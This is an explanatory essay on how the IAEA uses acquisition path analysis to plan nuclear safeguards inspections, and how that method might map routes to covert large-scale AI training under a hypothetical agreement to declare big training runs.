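# IAEA Acquisition Path Analysis and the Mapping of Routes to Covert AI Training

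## What nuclear safeguards verify, and what an AI training agreement would have to verify

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses acquisition path analysis to plan its inspections. The IAEA is the intergovernmental organisation that checks whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, through a system called safeguards. For a given state, IAEA analysts list the technically plausible ways the state could get material for a nuclear weapon. Inspectors then put most of their effort where the list suggests it will do the most good.

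If governments ever agreed to restrict the training of very large AI models, someone with a limited budget would similarly have to decide where to look for hidden training. Nobody appears to have published an acquisition path analysis for AI training, so a list of places to look has to be pieced together from work on chips, data centres and verification. That takes some background on both nuclear safeguards and AI training, and the nuclear side is older and better documented.

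### What a state declares to the IAEA

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges every other member to forgo nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. Non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement, for which the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template. The agreement covers all uranium, plutonium and thorium in the state's peaceful nuclear activities, on its own territory or under its control elsewhere.

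Most nuclear safeguards work is bookkeeping. The state divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas" and records what came into each one, what went out and what is left. It reports these figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare them with their own measurements. They then calculate how much material is unaccounted for in each area over a given period, and the limits of accuracy of that figure. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The stated aim is to detect in good time any diversion of a "significant quantity" of material, roughly what a state would need for one bomb, and to deter states by the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, for weapons or for purposes unknown.

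The safeguards obligation does not cover uranium mines and ore processing, and the full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Before that stage, the state reports little beyond certain exports and imports. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as a submarine reactor, provided it tells the IAEA first. It can turn down individual inspectors. The IAEA may ask for only the minimum information it needs and must protect commercial secrets.

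The Additional Protocol is an agreement that a state can sign in addition to its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model text in 1997. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the protocol gives inspectors wider access to information and places but does not change the scope of safeguards. The state already had to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA, and the protocol makes it easier to find out whether that declaration is complete. A state with a protocol reports on its uranium mines, for example, and on factories that make parts for enrichment centrifuges, where there may be no nuclear material. Inspectors can also make short-notice visits to places that are not declared nuclear facilities.

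The IAEA can conclude more about states that have protocols. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had protocols. For 75 of the 137, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which it calls the "broader conclusion". For another 61, it could reach that conclusion only for the material the state had declared. The 45 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol cannot receive the broader conclusion.

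The IAEA works from three "generic objectives", which are the same for every state with a comprehensive agreement. It seeks to detect:

- any diversion of declared nuclear material at declared facilities, as when an operator removes spent fuel rods from a storage pond and leaves dummies in their place;
- any undeclared production or processing of nuclear material at declared facilities, as when the operator of a known reactor irradiates extra uranium in it and keeps the resulting plutonium off the books;
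- any undeclared nuclear material or activities in the state as a whole, such as a secret enrichment plant.

Declared facilities here include smaller places that customarily hold some nuclear material, such as a university laboratory. The IAEA does not rank the three by importance.

### From facilities to the state as a whole

Material accounting is good at detecting diversion of declared material. It is much less effective at detecting a secret plant, because inspectors compare the state's records with what they find at sites the state has declared. An undeclared plant can run while every seal is intact and every material balance closes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a weapons programme in Iraq that routine visits to declared sites had missed.

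The gap lay mostly in practice, since the 1972 template already covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Inspectors had a right to assurance about the whole country but spent their time at the declared sites. An IAEA paper for the agency's 33rd General Conference in 1989 described the template as a move away from facility-specific arrangements and towards the full fuel cycle, the chain of processes from uranium ore to spent fuel, but with verification still taking place "at certain strategic points".

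The Board of Governors closed the gap in steps. In 1992 it reaffirmed the IAEA's right to ensure that all nuclear material in these states is under safeguards. In 1993 it found it essential to verify North Korea's first report on its nuclear material. In 1995 it extended this approach to every state with a comprehensive agreement, deciding that safeguards should verify the "correctness and completeness" of declarations. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true and complete if it leaves nothing out. Completeness is much harder to check, because measurements at known sites cannot establish it.

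The 1997 protocol supplied tools for that job, but inspectors could not use them at the level of single facilities, as Bytchkov and Cooley point out in *IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper from a Russian-US expert dialogue on the future of safeguards. The IAEA had to look at the country as a whole. It had already written its first evaluation of a whole state in 1995. It drew its first broader conclusion in 1999, and in 2001 it put into effect its first state-level safeguards approach, an internal plan of objectives and measures for one country.

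Since 2004, the IAEA has used the term "State-level concept" for this approach, in which it plans safeguards around a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole. By 2014 it had developed tailored approaches for 53 states, all of which had a protocol and the broader conclusion. Bytchkov and Cooley report that the number had reached 132 by the end of 2019. The concept created no new rights of inspection, as the IAEA emphasized in its 2014 document after member states had raised many questions about the concept the year before. The IAEA aims for "credible assurance" and accepts that absolute assurance is impossible.

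To turn the three objectives into tasks for inspectors in a particular country, the IAEA needs to know how that country could acquire weapons material. It uses path analysis to work this out.

### Accelerators, data centres and training compute

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. A computer runs huge amounts of text or other data through the model, measures how far the output is from what it should be, and adjusts the weights slightly, over and over. This takes an enormous amount of computation, nearly all of it simple arithmetic.

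Accelerators are chips built to do such arithmetic in parallel. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centres, which are buildings that house computers and supply them with electricity and cooling. To train a model, the operator connects thousands of accelerators with a very fast network into a group called a cluster, so that they can work on the model together.

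Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It comes from a simple product:

training compute = number of accelerators × operations per second of each × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of running time

A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations a second (about what a good data-centre chip of 2022 could manage), would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations if it ran at 40% of that speed for 100 days. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. Chips of this kind draw around 700 watts each, so the cluster would need about 7 megawatts, plus power for cooling and other equipment.

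A state can also trade chips for time. Half as many accelerators running for twice as long do the same number of operations, if nothing else changes. A limit on training compute therefore applies to a total that builds up over weeks or months, and a snapshot of a cluster on one day does not reveal that total.

Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and it leaves the model's weights fixed. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training took, although the total can become very large with many millions of users. During training, the accelerators have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them close together. An operator can spread inference over many separate machines because requests from different users are independent.

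The same accelerators can be used for training and inference, and it can be hard for a verifier to tell from outside a building whether those inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The two are also harder to separate now because developers do part of their training by having a model produce large numbers of answers, scoring them and adjusting the weights accordingly. Much of the computing in that process is inference.

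### An agreement to declare large training runs

Suppose a group of states agreed to declare every AI training run above a set amount of compute to a verifier, which could be an international body like the IAEA. The rule would cover runs by the states themselves and by anyone under their jurisdiction. Each declaration would give the run's location, accelerators and expected number of operations. The agreement would allow large runs but prohibit covert training, which means hiding a run above the threshold from the verifier.

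This hypothetical agreement is deliberately simple and leaves the size of the limit open. It resembles an example in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a rule that a model be trained with fewer than X operations. That RAND working paper draws on earlier literature and 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed. Its caution about such rules applies here too. Even if a verifier established beyond doubt that a state had complied, it would take a separate analysis to know whether the rule reduced the danger people were worried about.

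Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips used for several months, and divide the verifier's work into two parts. The first is to confirm that the models and outputs a state has declared were produced as the state claims and have any properties the rules require. The second is to check for undeclared activity. For this, the verifier has to account for how known data centres are used over time and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used for a violation.

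Much of this has parallels in nuclear safeguards. An unreported training run in a known data centre resembles undeclared production at a declared facility. A hidden data centre resembles a secret enrichment plant and raises the same problem of completeness. Diversion is a looser fit, but accelerators that leave a declared site and are not recorded anywhere else would be similar. Confidentiality is a concern in both cases. States would be letting outsiders near models, data and code that they want to protect from theft, and Baker and colleagues treat protecting those secrets as a condition for any workable scheme. They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with some confidence, but say that many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. For now, their claim is a forecast of what research will achieve.

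As of December 2026, no binding international limit on AI training appears to exist. Donald Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes any global regulation that would restrain AI (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) covers softer matters, which Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists as shared practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'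 Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

The agreement to declare large training runs is therefore a thought experiment for now. It is useful for asking which routes to covert training would be open to a state that had signed it and wanted to break it, and what those routes would have in common.

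## How the IAEA lists the paths to weapons material

Acquisition path analysis is a structured method for working out how a state could technically obtain nuclear material fit for a weapon. The IAEA defined the term this way for its member states in 2014. Each path is a sequence of steps that ends when the state has the material in a form that a weapon could use. In practice, that means at least one significant quantity of metal, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For each step, analysts write a technical objective, which is to detect that step.

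Analysts do not assess whether the state could then design the explosives and electronics needed for a bomb, because safeguards agreements concern nuclear material. They also do not judge whether the state wants a bomb. A country with a big civil nuclear industry and no interest in weapons will therefore have a long list of paths, some of which may be quicker than any open to a government that badly wants a bomb but has no nuclear industry.

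The IAEA leaves a state's motives out of this analysis because it has committed to treating states with the same kind of agreement alike, and because it answers to a board made up of states. Claims about what a country can build are also easier to check than guesses about its leaders' intentions, and leaders may change their minds or lose office in less time than it takes to build a reactor.

### Acquisition paths and diversion paths

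The IAEA uses acquisition path analysis only for states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, because only those agreements cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and have put only particular facilities, equipment or material under safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntarily offered some facilities for inspection. For these eight states the IAEA uses diversion path analysis, which covers only the ways a state could take material out of a safeguarded facility or misuse the facility or other safeguarded items.

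A research reactor, a small reactor that scientists use for experiments and for making medical isotopes, illustrates the difference. In a diversion path analysis, the IAEA lists four paths for such a reactor. The state could divert fresh fuel, fuel from the core or spent fuel, or it could secretly irradiate uranium in the reactor to make plutonium. This analysis covers only the reactor. If the reactor were in a state with a comprehensive agreement, analysts would also ask where the state could get the extra uranium and where it could extract the plutonium.

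Both kinds of analysis go back to the 1980s, when the IAEA was writing the Safeguards Criteria, its rulebook for inspecting each type of facility. Its analysts traced how a state could divert material from a facility and how long it would take to make that material usable in a weapon, then worked out which inspection activities would detect the diversion. The rulebook listed these activities but not their objectives, so inspectors concentrated on completing the activities. The first state-level approaches, which the IAEA introduced from 2001, still based inspections at declared facilities mainly on the Safeguards Criteria, with some adjustments. In 2014 the IAEA was updating these approaches so that its analysts would start from the objectives and choose activities to meet them. For states without the broader conclusion, it expected activities based on the Criteria to remain the main way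 of meeting the objectives at declared sites.

### What the analysts collect

The IAEA has a state evaluation group for every state with a safeguards agreement. This is a team of its own staff with expertise suited to that state's nuclear industry. Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues (2014), in *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity*, describe the IAEA guide that these groups follow when they analyse a state with a comprehensive agreement. The group:

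1. gathers information about the state's past, present and planned nuclear activities and infrastructure;
2. identifies the technically plausible paths and draws them as a diagram;
3. assesses each step on those paths, considering what the state is technically able to do and what actions it might take;
4. estimates how long the state would need to complete each path.

Much of the information for the first step comes from the state's own accounting reports and its questionnaires on the design of each facility. A state with an Additional Protocol also reports on research that involves no nuclear material and on its plans for the next ten years. Other states may report what they have exported to the state, and the group reads open sources such as scientific journals. The group uses all this to try to establish what the state has and what it could build itself, especially for enrichment and reprocessing.

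Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share, usually by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in thousands of centrifuges. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to a few per cent uranium-235, while weapons typically use around 90%.

In a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the irradiated uranium in acid and separates the plutonium chemically. Conversion plants change the chemical form of the material between these stages, for example from purified uranium ore to uranium hexafluoride, or from a plutonium compound to metal.

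### The Physical Model

The IAEA keeps track of all the ways of doing this in an internal reference work called the Physical Model, which covers every process in the fuel cycle and the traces each one leaves. The IAEA drafted it in the late 1990s, as part of the reforms that also produced the Additional Protocol, and updated some volumes in the mid-2000s with help from member states' experts. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA Department of Safeguards* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) compares it to an encyclopedia, which has broad coverage but cannot replace deep expertise in a particular process.

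Each major step of the fuel cycle has its own volume, divided by type of process. The enrichment volume, for instance, has separate chapters for enriching uranium metal and uranium hexafluoride, and the hexafluoride chapter treats centrifuges separately from gaseous diffusion, an older method that forces the gas through porous barriers. For each process, the model lists "indicators", the equipment, materials and techniques that go with it. A state would have to declare some of these, but it may have no duty to report others that are "dual-use" goods, which ordinary industry also buys.

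The model rates each indicator strong, medium or weak, according to how specific it is to one process. Uranium hexafluoride is not very specific, since it appears in several enrichment methods and at other stages of the fuel cycle, but an inspector would still be very interested to find it where there should be none. Reed and Feldman use this case to argue that specificity is too narrow a measure. They would also rate how relevant an item is to nuclear work of any kind and how necessary it is to the process. Makers of centrifuge rotors, for example, can use either maraging steel (a very strong alloy) or carbon fibre, so neither is essential, and finding no sign of one does not show that a state has no centrifuges.

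A state evaluation group listing paths can place what it knows about the state on the model's map of the fuel cycle and look for connections. A purchase of special steel, a published paper on rotor dynamics and an unexplained building may mean little separately, but much more if all three belong to the same process. Sharing one map also helps keep the lists consistent. If each group drew its own map, two states with similar industries could end up with different paths because their analysts had divided up the fuel cycle differently.

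According to Reed and Feldman, the model concentrates on plants that are already running at industrial scale. A secret plant may be small, and the IAEA would prefer to find it while the state is still doing research or building the plant. For example, a filament-winding machine, which can make carbon-fibre rotors, is an indicator of centrifuge enrichment, but nobody would expect to see one on the floor of a working enrichment plant. Reed and Feldman therefore want the IAEA to reorganize the model by phase, from research and construction through operation to closure. They were not part of the IAEA's own revision process, and their criticism describes the model as it stood in 2021.

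### Four ways to take a step

The Physical Model shows which processes lead to weapons material, and analysts then have to consider how a state could carry out each of them without the IAEA noticing. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, distinguish four kinds of action in *Standardizing Acquisition Path Analysis*:

- **Diversion:** the state takes material that it has declared.
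- **Misuse:** it uses a declared facility to produce material that it does not declare.
- **Clandestine production:** it produces material in a facility that the IAEA does not know about.
- **Undeclared import:** it gets the material from abroad and does not report it.

A state can combine these actions on one path, so the number of paths rises quickly. For example, a state with declared uranium, one declared research reactor and no reprocessing plant has nine paths to plutonium. It could divert uranium or secretly import it, make it into "targets" (pieces shaped to go into the reactor) in a secret workshop, irradiate them in either the declared reactor or a secret one, and reprocess them. These choices make four paths. Importing finished targets adds two more, one for each reactor. Starting from spent fuel, diverted or imported, adds another two, and importing separated plutonium adds one.

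If the state also has a declared "hot cell", a shielded room in which technicians handle highly radioactive material by remote control, it might be able to reprocess irradiated uranium there instead of in a secret plant. Eight of the nine paths include reprocessing, so each of these now has two versions, and the total rises to 17. This simple count leaves out secret uranium mines and all enrichment. It also doesn't reflect whether the state could build a secret reactor, which analysts have to judge before they call a path plausible.

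### From a conversion plant to plutonium

In its 2014 document, the IAEA gives a worked example of a path for a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. The state diverts uranium from the plant, makes it into targets at an undeclared facility, and puts the targets into the reactor, where some of the uranium turns into plutonium. It then reprocesses the targets to separate the plutonium.

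The IAEA sets a technical objective for each step, and each technical objective serves one of the three generic objectives.

| What the state does | Technical objective | Generic objective |
|---|---|---|
| Diverts uranium from the conversion plant | Detect the diversion of declared uranium | Detect diversion of declared material at declared facilities |
| Makes targets at an undeclared facility | Detect undeclared manufacture of targets | Detect undeclared material or activities in the state as a whole |
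| Irradiates the targets in the declared reactor | Detect misuse of the reactor to irradiate undeclared targets | Detect undeclared production or processing at declared facilities |
| Reprocesses the targets in secret | Detect undeclared reprocessing | Detect undeclared material or activities in the state as a whole |

Inspectors know where two of these steps would take place, so they can check the material balance at the conversion plant and watch what goes in and out of the reactor. The target workshop and the reprocessing plant could be anywhere in the country. But the state needs all four steps to succeed, so the IAEA could stop it by detecting any one of them in time. For example, a missing batch of uranium at the conversion plant would alert the IAEA even if inspectors never found the workshop.

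A second example in the same document begins with spent fuel, which already contains plutonium. The state diverts fuel assemblies from declared reactors, reprocesses them in the hot cell of a declared research reactor, and converts the plutonium to metal at an undeclared location. Both examples include reprocessing, but here the state misuses a declared facility, so the IAEA can use different tools against it. For the hot cell, the IAEA lists inspections and "design information verification", in which inspectors check that a facility matches the state's description of it. For the undeclared conversion, it lists only the evaluation of open sources and, where the state has an Additional Protocol, short-notice visits. A technical objective therefore has to specify the kind of location as well as the process.

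The IAEA has to rank the objectives and set a performance target for each before it can decide how often inspectors should visit and how hard they should look. *Developing a State-Level Safeguards Approach* (Renis, Radecki and Morizot, 2016), a paper by three IAEA officials, illustrates this process with a case study of one state.

### Why secret processing stays on the list

In both of the IAEA's examples, the state carries out at least one step at a place that inspectors do not know about. Most paths include such a step, because a state that has diverted uranium or spent fuel still has to process it and will probably not want to do so under IAEA surveillance. An exception is a state that secretly imports finished weapons material and has nothing left to process.

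The IAEA made cautious assumptions about hidden plants long before it planned safeguards state by state. When it wrote the Safeguards Criteria in the 1980s, it could not rule out that a state already had everything it needed to turn diverted material into a usable form. Inspectors therefore had to allow for the worst case, a finished plant that could start processing the material as soon as it left the declared site.

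Acquisition path analysis lets the IAEA consider what a particular state is able to do instead of assuming the worst about every state. The IAEA can give a state with no nuclear engineers lower priority than one that has run a reprocessing plant for decades. But it cannot drop secret processing from either state's list of paths, because the objective of detecting undeclared activities applies to both, however small their nuclear industries.

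This part of the analysis is also much harder to quantify. At a declared facility, the IAEA can adjust the frequency and intensity of its inspections to reach a chosen probability of detection. It can also search for secret plants and undeclared imports, but the Livermore researchers point out that it has only limited control over how well those searches work. Satellite images, for example, are of little use if nobody knows where to look.

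The researchers propose scoring how exposed a given type of hidden plant would be to detection, rather than estimating the probability that the IAEA would find it. They combine this score with a structured judgement of the state's ability to build and run the plant. The scores can help analysts compare types of hidden plant and can make them explain their reasoning. However, the scores cannot be compared directly with the detection probabilities for declared sites, because a given score does not correspond to a fixed probability that the IAEA would succeed.

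### Could the state do it, and how quickly?

For each step on a path, the state evaluation group has to judge whether the state could carry it out and how long it would take. The group can calculate some of this. As a rough rule, a reactor that runs on natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. A 25-megawatt reactor would need about 320 days at full power to make 8 kilograms, and a 5-megawatt reactor would need more than four years. Secret targets in a research reactor would probably produce plutonium more slowly, because they compete for neutrons with the reactor's normal work.

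The time a whole path takes also depends on which steps the state can take at once. In an invented example, irradiation takes 11 months, building a secret reprocessing laboratory takes 18, and separating the plutonium and turning it into metal takes another two. If the state does one step after another, it needs 31 months. If it starts building the laboratory on the day irradiation begins, it needs 20, and if the laboratory already exists, it needs 13. The group therefore needs to know what a state may already have built as well as how good its engineers are.

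Few people are experts in every stage of the fuel cycle, and a state evaluation group may have to assess a uranium mine, a chemical plant and a reactor on the same path. The IAEA has therefore asked its member states for reference materials to help groups judge whether a state could complete each step towards one significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal. Idaho National Laboratory in the United States has been writing some of these since 2019 (Koudelka, Yang and colleagues, 2022, *Introducing a Digitized IAEA Acquisition Path Analyses*). Its documents cover a plutonium path from mining and milling the ore, through conversion and fuel fabrication, to building and running a reactor.

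The reactor in these documents runs on natural uranium and uses graphite or heavy water to slow its neutrons. A state that chose this design could skip enrichment, one of the most difficult steps and one of the things the IAEA looks for hardest. Koudelka and colleagues' steps end with running the reactor, when the plutonium is still inside the irradiated fuel, so a group would need other information to judge whether the state could reprocess it. The laboratory has also been turning the documents into a visual tool that shows inspectors the whole path at once.

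In 2014, Nakao and colleagues reported on the difficulties the groups had met in using the guide. They suggested ways to make the forms for assessing steps clearer and proposed software to support the work. By 2018, Los Alamos National Laboratory was showing the IAEA an Acquisition Path Analysis Tool that could combine data from several sources (Miller, 2018, *Capabilities of the Acquisition Path Analysis Tool (APAT) for Integration of Multi-source Data*).

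The IAEA now has its own path analysis tool, Pathfinder (Vincze, Mesojedec et al., *PATHFINDER*, 2026), which grew out of a project to make state-level approaches more consistent. Because these approaches existed for 133 states by the end of 2022 (IAEA, *Development of a Safeguards approach*), many groups have to apply the same method in the same way. Pathfinder standardizes the path analysis, and groups can then use the results to work out the minimum inspection effort.

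## How the IAEA turns paths into inspection priorities

A state evaluation group's list of paths contains more steps than inspectors could watch equally closely, so the IAEA has to set priorities. From around 1990 it based them on the type of facility and the material inside. It now tries to base them on the paths open to each state, although the newer system keeps much of the older one.

### Amounts, deadlines and probabilities

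Under the older system, the Safeguards Criteria, the IAEA uses an amount of material, a deadline and a probability to decide how much checking a facility needs.

A state needs a significant quantity of nuclear material to complete a path. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Mayhew notes in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* that the figure allows for losses during processing and manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

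The deadline, called a timeliness goal, is the time within which the IAEA aims to detect that a state has abruptly taken a significant quantity or more. It depends on how much work the state would still have to do before it could use the material in a weapon. "Direct-use" material needs no further enrichment or time in a reactor, though a state would first have to extract any that is in spent fuel.

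| Material | Example | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-use, unirradiated | Separated plutonium | One month |
| Direct-use, irradiated | Plutonium in spent fuel | Three months |
| Indirect-use | Natural or low-enriched uranium | One year |

The IAEA aims for a detection probability of 20% (low), 50% (medium) or 90% (high), depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. It reserves the higher levels for direct-use material.

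To see how much work these levels require, suppose a store holds 200 identical cans of plutonium, and a state would have to empty eight of them to get a significant quantity. Inspectors pick cans at random and always recognise an empty one. They have to check 6 cans for a 20% chance of finding at least one empty can, 17 for a 50% chance and 50 for a 90% chance. Moving from medium to high roughly triples the work at this store, and the IAEA has to take the extra hours from other work.

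### The trouble with a checklist

According to Mayhew, the Criteria have 13 chapters of 17 criteria each, covering different types of facility and other locations, and many inspectors regarded them as a checklist. Herman Nackaerts, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, told a symposium in 2010 that the prevailing approaches were twenty or more years old and "still very much prescriptive and criteria driven".

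Under the Criteria, inspectors treat two identical power reactors in different countries in much the same way. Suppose one country has a reprocessing plant and the other has no laboratory that can handle spent fuel. The first could turn diverted fuel into plutonium metal within months, while the second would have to build a plant first. Equal inspection effort at both reactors is probably too little for the first country or too much for the second.

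A checklist also makes it easy to mistake completing activities for meeting objectives. In 2014, the IAEA said that under the newer system it would evaluate its work by asking whether the planned activities could meet the technical objectives, whether inspectors carried out all of them, and whether they did so to the planned level.

Money was another reason for the change. In the five years before the 2014 document, the IAEA took on 136 more facilities and other locations, and 14% more nuclear material, without a matching increase in resources. The pressure has continued, and the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) shows the safeguards department planning for a growing workload and strained budgets.

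### Ranking the objectives

In the newer system, the IAEA gives each technical objective a priority, and the priority determines how often inspectors carry out the relevant checks and how thoroughly. The IAEA listed five considerations for setting priorities:

- for a state with a comprehensive agreement, whether its nuclear industry and technical skills would let it complete a particular path;
- for a state where safeguards cover only certain facilities or items, whether it could divert material from them or misuse them;
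- the stage of the fuel cycle, with priority for material that a state could readily make into a weapon;
- how well the IAEA is able to meet the objective;
- how many paths the objective covers.

The first two are alternatives, so only four apply to any one state.

These considerations can conflict. In the earlier example of a state with one research reactor, eight of the nine paths to plutonium involve reprocessing, while only three use the declared reactor. Counting paths therefore favours searching for reprocessing. But the reprocessing would take place in a secret plant, where the IAEA is least able to meet the objective, while inspectors can check the declared reactor whenever they visit it. The 2014 document has no formula for weighing these considerations against each other. Researchers outside the IAEA have proposed formal ways of ranking paths. Counting paths also has consequences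 for AI training.

Cooley and Moran's *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* gives two examples of how priorities might differ between states. If a state has the technical ability to build a centrifuge plant, the IAEA might put more effort into detecting the production or import of uranium hexafluoride. If a state has the broader conclusion, the IAEA might accept a lower probability of detecting the diversion of spent fuel from a power reactor, or a longer time to detect it.

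The IAEA also aims, where possible, to identify more than one measure for each objective. Planners can then compare costs and have an alternative if one measure proves impractical. For example, a state's laws may not allow cameras to send data abroad, or its facility operators may be unable to receive inspectors at short notice.

One alternative to frequent scheduled visits is a "mailbox", a system in which the operator regularly files figures on what the plant is doing. The system stamps each entry with the date and time, and no one can withdraw or change it. Inspectors arrive at random and compare the entries with what they find. They might check any entry, so the operator has to keep them all truthful. By 2014, inspectors were making random short-notice visits to 46 facilities in 13 states, and there were arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities.

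### From priorities to targets

Ranking the objectives did not determine how much checking was enough, because an objective could have a high priority without anyone having decided what probability of detection it required. The IAEA (2018) included among its 15 top-priority capabilities the ability to work out the frequency and intensity of its checks from performance targets, which state how well a technical objective has to be met. Three US officials, Goodman, Adams and Lockwood (2019), argued in *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level* that the IAEA needed such targets for planning and for judging afterwards whether safeguards had worked. They thought that well-defined targets would also ease worries about discrimination.

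From 2019 to 2023, the IAEA ran a project to make its state-level approaches more consistent. The Director General describes the resulting procedure in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The procedure currently applies to states that have an Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion.

Analysts begin with the length of each path, meaning the time the state would need to complete it. They call a path near-term if it would take two years or less, medium-term if between two and five, and long-term if five or more. The long-term category seems to be a change, since Bytchkov and Cooley wrote in 2020 that the IAEA counted a path as technically plausible only if the state could complete it within five years.

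The IAEA then sets a coverage goal, or how likely it wants to be to detect a state taking a path, for each path. The goal is higher for short paths and for paths that involve sensitive material, such as separated plutonium, or the misuse of enrichment or reprocessing plants. If a state could extract plutonium from its spent fuel within a year, that path would have a higher goal than one that began with building a reactor.

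The performance targets for the individual steps must together meet the coverage goal for the path. The Director General gives no formula for this, but simple probability illustrates the idea. If a path has two steps and inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting each, they have a 75% chance of detecting at least one. With a goal of 75%, the IAEA could set a target of 50% for both steps, or 75% for one and no target for the other. The second plan might cost less if inspectors are visiting that site anyway. This arithmetic assumes that the two chances are independent, but they may not be, because a state that is good at hiding one step may be good at hiding both.

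Under IAEA guidance, the targets depend partly on which measures are available and how efficient they are. The IAEA can therefore meet its goal for a path mainly through checks at declared sites, even if it has little chance of finding the secret part. For undeclared steps, besides using short-notice visits and open sources, the IAEA may set a target for how often analysts reassess the state's ability to enrich uranium, build reactors and reprocess fuel. Reassessment could show that a path has become shorter, but that is quite different from finding a hidden building.

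Finally, the state evaluation group chooses the measures that will meet the targets and decides how often and how thoroughly to use them. It looks for savings, such as using one inspection for several objectives or visiting neighbouring facilities on the same trip.

Vincze and colleagues at the IAEA and Los Alamos National Laboratory describe Pathfinder, which supports much of this. A group uses it to apply the standard coverage goals to the state's paths and assign performance targets that meet those goals. Pathfinder then gives the group a minimum frequency and intensity for each safeguards measure. The group still has to fit these into a workable year of inspections, and it can plan more than the minimum.

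### Who has a state-level approach so far

The IAEA's most recent total appears to be from the end of 2022, when 133 states had state-level approaches. According to Mayhew, the 131 states that had one at the end of 2019 already held 97% of all safeguarded nuclear material in states with comprehensive agreements, measured in significant quantities.

Coverage was thinner where safeguards were weaker. Bytchkov and Cooley report that 27 states without an Additional Protocol had a state-level approach at the end of 2019. All 27 had a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual procedures for states with very little nuclear material. Ten other states had a comprehensive agreement but neither protocol, and none of them had a state-level approach.

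The IAEA has used the new procedure for fewer states, developing or updating approaches for 45 by June 2025. It is still adapting the procedure for states that have a protocol but no broader conclusion, and for states that have no protocol.

For almost all of the 45 states, the average number of visits and inspections that the IAEA expects to make each year stayed the same or fell, while a few states needed slightly more. The Director General notes that this fits the need to stay within existing resources. The old approaches may already have been close to the right level of effort, or the IAEA may have chosen goals it could meet with the resources it had. The number of visits alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

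### What the IAEA keeps to itself

Outsiders know how the IAEA sets its priorities, but not the priorities themselves. The state-level approaches are internal documents, and according to Bytchkov and Cooley, even the state concerned does not see its own. The IAEA does consult the state on the measures that inspectors will use in the field. The Director General's 2025 description of the new procedure contains no figures for coverage goals or performance targets.

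The IAEA sends its member states a yearly safeguards report that it does not release to the public, although copies have often leaked. Bytchkov and Cooley complain that even this report has too little detail for member states to judge whether safeguards in a particular country were effective. They also note that nobody outside the IAEA has independently assessed the state-level approaches.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a government that could see which of its paths had the lowest coverage goals would know which one to take. The approaches may also draw on commercially sensitive information about a state's industry. But secrecy makes it hard for a state to find out whether inspectors treat it the same way as its neighbours, and this became the main subject of a long dispute.

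### The dispute over discrimination

The IAEA had used the term "State-level concept" for eight years before the concept met serious opposition, at a Board of Governors meeting in June 2012. Mayhew, who interviewed former officials and diplomats, traces the timing to several events close together. Nackaerts' speech in 2010 had made the concept sound new. The IAEA had also been using the phrase "information-driven safeguards", which it dropped after 2011 and which some states took to mean inspections based on foreign intelligence. In 2011, the Board had found Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations, largely based on American intelligence. The IAEA then described how the concept worked in more detail in its annual report, without consulting the Board about those details.

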